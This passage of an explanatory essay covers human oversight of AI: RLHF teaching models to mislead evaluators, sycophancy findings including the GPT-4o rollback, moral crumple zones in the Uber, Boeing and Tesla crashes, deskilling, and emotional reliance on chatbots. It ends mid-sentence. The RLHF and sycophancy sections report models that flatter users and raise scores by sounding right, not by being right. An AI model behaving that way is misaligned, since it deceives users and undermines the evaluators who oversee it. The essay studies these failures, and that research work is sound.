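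However, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the experiment had serious faults. In the passage task, the reward models never received the passage. The language model was given only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by sounding right. When the critics supplied the full text and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long texts either.

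The original study still shows that this kind of training can make people worse at judging a model, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. Together, the two experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether the score can reflect correctness. In line with this, the models that Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

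### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users when it should correct or challenge them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. In 15,000 comparisons of answers by human raters, the raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, other things being equal, though they also tended to prefer truthful ones.

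In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

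In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training for sycophancy. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. The later training is therefore the likely source of this behaviour, but raters' comparisons may not be the only cause, because developers also use this stage to teach models to imitate example answers.

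Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

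But raters favor agreement more in some settings than in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three large sets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, but trailed by 2.3 points in a dataset designed to collect diverse values.

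That contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, since she may believe a mistake contained in her question. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are a particularly risky source of training data. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't confirm the conjecture.

Training doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a short profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven points. An AI grader judged whether the agreement was inappropriate. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) had already criticised the field for not studying how people perceive sycophancy.

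### Which human judgements remain

Developers can reply that they rely less and less on raw human ratings and that, where possible, they let a computer check the answer. Automated checking is the strongest part of this reply, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how elegantly the model wrote it. But somebody still has to decide what to check, and the two simple tests in Wen's programming task were not enough. Many questions, such as how to answer someone who is grieving, have no test at all.

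AI can also help raters or replace them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that language models are more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions. Its combination of AI and human labelling matched the original human labels in 87% of uncontroversial comparisons and 77% of potentially controversial ones. The lower figure may partly reflect real disagreement between people, which better checking would not remove. When people check an AI's labels, automation bias can return. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators had a weak tendency to save themselves work by reporting too few of the AI's errors, and that bonuses for the best performers made little difference.

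Another approach is to write down principles and have an AI judge answers by them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those judgements rewarded sycophancy anyway. The researchers could prevent this by not allowing sycophancy a positive weight in the reward model, but that works only for faults that somebody has thought to list.

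The wording of principles can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write grading rules for values such as "social harmony", and one of the rules was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on rules for 20 values they had picked as likely to cause sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on rules for the opposite values. Values picked at random had mixed effects.

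Correcting one bias can create another. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, designed not to favour long answers, tended to penalise them even when they were correct.

People therefore still write the principles, choose the tests, decide whose ratings count and how much, and approve the release. These judgements are fewer, but each matters more. A rater's mistake affects one comparison among thousands, while a badly worded principle affects every answer that the AI judge grades. But the people who write principles can spend weeks on them and ask for criticism, which a rater with three minutes can't do.

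Before OpenAI released a sycophantic update to one of its models, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak test for sycophancy, because people who enjoy agreement tend to approve of a model that learned to agree from other users' ratings.

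## Responsibility when people are given tasks they cannot do

OpenAI accepted the blame for releasing its sycophantic update, but after an accident, blame often goes to the person closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

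One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted.

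American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong.

Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from a scapegoat, such as a junior employee whom a manager picks to take the blame, because nobody has to plan a moral crumple zone. The operator can end up with the blame because everyone can see their mistake on the day, while the design decisions behind it may be years old.

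A moral crumple zone, in which operators take the blame for a failure they had little control over, doesn't always form. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and investigators had already spent months on the accidents by the time the public heard of them. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. She also acknowledges that the operators in some of them made real mistakes.

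### When nobody seems to be to blame

In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves the blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame is misplaced. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of learning machines are in principle unable to predict what those machines will do, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either accept the gap or give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic.

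The distinction affects which remedy is appropriate. If an operator has become a moral crumple zone, a court or an employer can put more of the blame on the people who had control. In a responsibility gap, nobody had that control, and the best remedy may be to compensate the victims without blaming anyone, for example through compulsory insurance.

Matthias concludes too quickly that makers are blameless because their machines are unpredictable. A dog owner can't predict whom her dog will bite, but if it has bitten people before, she can predict that it will probably bite somebody. Likewise, a company may be unable to foresee a particular mistake by its software but still know that the software makes mistakes of that kind. Real gaps in responsibility are probably rarer than he suggests, and most likely where a machine fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

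### The argument from "ought implies can"

Calling someone a moral crumple zone implies that she deserves less blame than she gets. The usual reason is the principle that "ought implies can", often credited to Immanuel Kant, which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. For a person who checks a machine's work, the argument runs:

1. A person is to blame for failing to do something only if she could have done it.
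2. Almost nobody can keep a close watch, hour after hour, on a machine that rarely fails.
3. So a reviewer who misses a failure because her attention lapsed is not fully to blame.
4. Whoever set her the task knew, or should have known, that people can't do it.
5. They could have arranged the work differently.
6. So they bear much of the blame.

Whether a person is to blame for a failure depends on whether she could have prevented it at any point, including before she began the task. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she is still to blame because she could have left the car at home. A reviewer who is too tired to do her job because she stayed up all night playing cards is in a similar position, since she could have slept before her shift.

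Critics can fairly object that vigilance is hard but not impossible. Even Mackworth's tired volunteers improved when urged to try harder, and a reviewer could probably have noticed any particular error she missed. But if she catches 98% of errors, which would be excellent, her chance of catching 100 in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so she will very probably miss at least one. It would be unfair to blame her for a miss merely because she could have caught that error. A fairer standard is whether she missed more than a conscientious person would in the same job.

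This standard also helps answer the objection that some reviewers do catch the errors. In Skitka's flight simulation, one student out of 40 never followed the aid's wrong advice. That student's success doesn't show that the other 39 were careless. If 39 had succeeded, it would be reasonable to ask whether the one who failed had been careless.

Agreeing to do a task doesn't give someone the ability to do it. This matters for another objection, that professionals accept their roles knowingly, as pilots do under American aviation rules that make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Someone who accepts a job takes on a duty to do the parts she can, such as sleeping before a shift, putting her phone away and telling her manager when she can't keep up. Her consent also counts for less if nobody told her how badly people do at the task.

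Some evidence suggests that excusing reviewers might make them less careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. That is a good reason to hold reviewers accountable for what they can control. But the same reasoning applies to employers, because a company that can leave all the blame with its operator has less reason to pay for a second operator.

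Organisations differ in whether the people who set a task knew that it was too hard. Official investigators have examined this closely in two cases.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, was sitting behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

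| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It registers an imminent crash and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the system begins a gradual slowdown |
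| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the system did not alert the operator during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not use it to reduce the impact.

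The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with the braking on and the sensors working perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. The true number was probably higher, since Uber usually checked only after someone reported a problem.

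Vasquez's conduct makes her case an awkward example for the "ought implies can" argument. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

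Her lawyers disputed part of this account. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, they said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone. If that is true, her work for Uber distracted her, and Uber bears more of the responsibility.

If the NTSB is right that Vasquez was streaming a television show, fading attention doesn't excuse her, because she could have chosen not to stream it even though people can't choose to stay alert for hours. But the NTSB also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. After that many trips a phone becomes tempting, and an employer can predict that some operators will give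 in. This makes Uber more to blame without making Vasquez less so, just as two lifeguards who wander off can each be fully to blame if a child drowns.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

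In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", LAist reported. Her lawyer answered that a crash had only been a matter of time without a second employee in the car.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. This ranking is little guide to who deserves more blame, because the NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and it does not assign fault. Based on its findings, Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She had real control over whether she watched the road, but prosecutors did not charge anyone who had decided how much would depend on her watching it.

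Uber could have decided otherwise. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also relied on people to step in when an automated system on its 737 MAX failed, although that system was not AI. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down to help prevent a stall. Fortune (2020) reported that on each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a single failed sensor triggered MCAS by mistake, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

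Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault in about four seconds, the figure in federal guidelines. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the test took place in 2012 and six internal reports mentioned the result, but Boeing never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumption was wrong.

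The NTSB was concerned that the pilots in both crashes had not responded as the safety analysis assumed. It also criticised FAA guidance for letting manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction about simultaneous alerts. According to Aerospace America, the NTSB noted that multiple alerts can add to pilots' workload and had not prompted the crews on these flights to carry out the right procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested the combined effect of those alerts. Endsley told the House committee that the NTSB and an international review had both cited neglect of human factors.

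The "ought implies can" argument fits these pilots much better than it fits Vasquez. They were doing everything they could think of to save the aircraft, and most pilots had never heard of the system that was pushing it down. The task was not impossible, since another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the first crash and landed safely with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. But a design that depends on pilots to prevent a catastrophe has to work for nearly every crew, including one without a third pilot.

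Boeing's best defence is that it followed the rules. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), a draft FAA review found that Boeing had met all certification requirements, though it implied that both Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about reaction times. A single slow response in a simulator also can't establish how fast pilots usually respond. But it was reason enough to test more pilots, and the FAA couldn't ask for that because Boeing didn't share the result. The argument requires only that whoever set the task should have known it was too hard, and some people at Boeing had direct evidence that it was.

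In 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with defrauding the government by misleading regulators about MCAS. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and an appeals court refused to revive the case (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The same court declined to rehear it in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

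### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to decide who is responsible in cases like these. They propose two conditions for saying that people control an automated system, neither of which requires anyone to operate it directly.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Uber's test car and the 737 MAX's MCAS both failed this condition. Everybody involved in Uber's tests presumably wanted the car to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed, but it did not reliably do so away from crosswalks, and it delayed braking for a second after detecting that it was about to hit someone. The 737 MAX pilots had every reason to keep the nose up, but MCAS pushed it down in response to a false sensor reading.

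The tracing condition is that investigators can trace any outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who can understand what the system does and her own responsibility for it. Vasquez meets part of this condition, since the NTSB found that she knew how the system worked. But the design required constant attention that few people could have given, so investigators should also trace the crash to the engineers who delayed the braking and the managers who removed the second operator. They could have worked out the combined effect of those two decisions, although it is less clear that anyone did. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

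In the 737 MAX case, responsibility can be traced to the people at Boeing who knew about the ten-second test and still relied on a four-second response, not to pilots who had never heard of MCAS. Neither case involves a responsibility gap, because in both, people could have foreseen the danger and reduced it.

Read literally, the tracing condition is too easy to satisfy because it requires only one person with the right understanding. Boeing's test pilot understood the danger and described it accurately, but the assumption stayed in place. A company could meet the condition by employing someone who understands the system but has no authority over it, and that person could easily become a moral crumple zone. The condition should also require that the person have the power to change the design or stop its use, much as Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have causal power.

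### How courts and laws divide the blame

Philosophers can hold two people fully responsible for the same death, but a court that awards compensation usually has to decide what share each must pay. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

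In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims.

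Tesla says McGee is entirely to blame, and it appealed after the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. A trade association of manufacturers argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

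McGee could easily have left his phone on the floor, so he cannot use "ought implies can" as an excuse. But a driver who believes his car can look after itself will see less danger in reaching for a phone, so a company that encourages this belief makes the mistake more likely. The jury's verdict is compatible with both points, since it assigned most of the fault to the driver but also awarded punitive damages that gave Tesla a strong financial reason to change its behaviour.

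The size of that incentive is also in dispute. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to set the verdict aside. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March.

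Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, tries to settle part of the question in advance. Under the Act, prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driver's seat over how a car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control. The company responsible for the system answers to the regulator instead. The person becomes responsible again once the car has signalled her to take over and she has had enough time to do so. Regulators can find out how much time is enough only by testing ordinary drivers, including some who have had nothing to do for the past hour.

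## Dependence on AI: lost skills and emotional reliance

A driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may need several seconds to take over from her car. If the car has done nearly all her driving for five years, she may no longer drive well enough to take over at all, in which case her reliance on the car has become dependence.

Reliance, unlike dependence, is use that a person can give up with little difficulty or harm. The two look alike while the system works, so figures on how often people use a chatbot don't measure how many of them depend on it.

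### When dependence is objectionable

A very short-sighted person can't work without her glasses, but nobody thinks the optician has wronged her. The glasses didn't cause her poor eyesight. She can tell at once if a lens is wrong, and many shops will sell her another pair.

People who use calculators for years get slow at long division. This loss is tolerable because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and someone who mistypes a number can often see that the answer is ten times too big. The user also still decides what to calculate. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, treats this as the main difference from generative AI, which can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

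A hospital that can't work during a computer outage is a worse case. Nurses may remember how to keep paper charts, but that won't help if the drug records exist only on a server. Managers know that outages happen, and the patients who would suffer had no say in how much the hospital relies on its computers.

Lost skills are hardest to notice in a profession that no longer trains beginners. Suppose radiologists give AI the simple scans on which juniors used to learn. No individual gets worse, because the seniors keep their skills and the juniors never acquire any. If careers last 35 years and ages are evenly spread, fewer than 3% of radiologists retire each year. If people notice the problem after ten years and training takes another ten, 57% of the specialists will have retired before the first new one finishes training.

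Dependence is therefore acceptable in itself, but it becomes objectionable when a system may well fail or disappear and people could neither notice in time nor manage without it. It is worse if the people who would be harmed did not choose it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after.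 The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. But this was an observational study that compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully.

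Much of the fall also came from a few people. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates were partly due to luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and called it an early signal.

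Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A clinic could probably restore motivation and focus much faster than it could retrain its doctors.

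A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which are quicker to record than adenomas because adenomas need a laboratory test.

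| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse after using the AI than before. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so this trial too compared different periods. An editorial on a third colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's results reassuring as well.

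Whether a loss of this kind matters to patients depends on how often the AI is available. If doctors find adenomas in a share b of colonoscopies with AI and a share d without it, and the AI works in a share q of them, the overall rate is

q × b + (1 − q) × d.

Taking the Polish fall at face value, d is 22.4% and the clinics have to beat the 28.4% they achieved before they had AI. The answer then turns on b:

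| Assumption about detection with AI (b) | AI has to be working in at least |
|---|---|
| 36.5%, the old rate plus the average gain of 8.1 points in 20 randomised trials | 43% of colonoscopies |
| 30.5%, the new, lower rate plus the same gain | 74% |
| 25.3%, the rate with AI in the Polish clinics | No share is enough |

Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in some of the trials in the second row may have done worse without AI because they were getting used to having it, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% in the third row could be chance, though it would be alarming if it were confirmed.

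### Ten minutes of help with fractions

People can also fail to build a skill in the first place, which researchers can test with a randomized experiment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use a chatbot that had been given the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The group that had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 73% for the others.

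The researchers' exclusion rule exaggerated that gap. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed a quarter of the people working alone but only 3% of those who had a chatbot to solve the problems for them. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), and the AI group was no longer clearly more likely to skip problems.

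How people used the chatbot seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to persevere. The experiment is good evidence that copying answers is a poor way to practice, but it can't establish what years of copying would do.

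### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator to do a sum. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

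In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were. Those working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, so many who followed the chatbot into an error would probably have made the same error without it. Accuracy is a fairer measure. It was 45.8% for people working alone, 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. If the chatbot were right on half the questions, people with access to it would average about 51%, better than people without it. On these figures, the chatbot would have to be wrong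 on nearly two-thirds of questions before access to it lowered people's overall accuracy.

Following the chatbot was therefore reasonable overall, but people followed it almost as readily when it was wrong. Their average confidence was also higher with the chatbot (77%) than without it (65%), and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

Feedback helped people reject wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) separated feedback from payment in a related set of experiments. People discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. Those who learned the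 correct answer after each conversation came to trust an AI that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that information, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, slightly more often than the one that was always right.

Both sets of experiments measured what people did while the AI was available, so they are evidence of reliance. Neither tested whether people reasoned less well afterwards. But the experiments suggest why lost skill would matter. Outside a laboratory, nobody tells users the right answer after each question, so they often have to work out for themselves whether the AI was wrong.

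### Skills that nobody needs any more

People can lose many skills without harm. Few people can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In the paper's view, she has lost a skill without losing any power over her life. She would lose power only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on it.

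This reply to worries about deskilling is right about most skills, but it fails when people still need the skill to check the machine or take over from it. Navigation by the stars is a borderline case. The US Naval Academy dropped the subject and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. A warship's crew may then have nobody to ask for directions, whereas a hiker doesn't need to learn the skill because she can ask someone the way if her phone fails.

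Checking work can be easier than doing it. An official can check a suspicious payslip by calling the employer, for example. But a doctor who has to decide whether a spot marked by an AI system is an adenoma needs to know what an adenoma looks like, because she has no simpler way to check during the examination.

Replacing the machine is harder because it requires enough skilled people at short notice. Not everyone has to keep the skill. One good navigator may be enough for a ship, but a hospital that loses its AI needs most of its doctors to manage without it immediately. The few who keep a skill must also learn it first, and Bainbridge worried about how later generations of plant operators would do so.

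### Chatbots as company

People can also depend on a chatbot for comfort. Losing it then hurts them even if they have lost no skills. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of those who had used AI this way used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps.

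Some users do benefit. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard, and others in which structured programmes reduced anxiety. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but those answers still deserve to be taken seriously.

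The benefits look smaller when researchers compare a chatbot with something else. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on the university's trial with 296 new students. For two weeks, each texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people. Compared with playing word games, a daily chat with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and was less habit-forming.

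Heavy use is harder to study because researchers can't easily force people into it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. But the researchers assigned people to voice or text and to different topics, not to an amount of use, so people having a bad month may have used the chatbot more because of it. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how these people would have changed without one.

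Kirk and colleagues got closer to a cause by varying the chatbot instead of the time people spent using it. They adjusted a model's internal workings so that it did more or less to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions and confiding in them. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions initially scored 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the month, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the warmer versions.

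Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, which psychologists also find in addiction. People enjoyed the chatbot less but became more attached to it, and the month brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. The comparison with addiction has limits. The warmer versions raised sadness at parting by only six points out of 100, and much of the increase came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. People can also be sad to lose something that was good for them. The result is worrying because people also felt less understood as the month went on.

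### What people hand over in real conversations

Trials with short daily chats tend to miss the people who are worst affected. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. An AI classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. It looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

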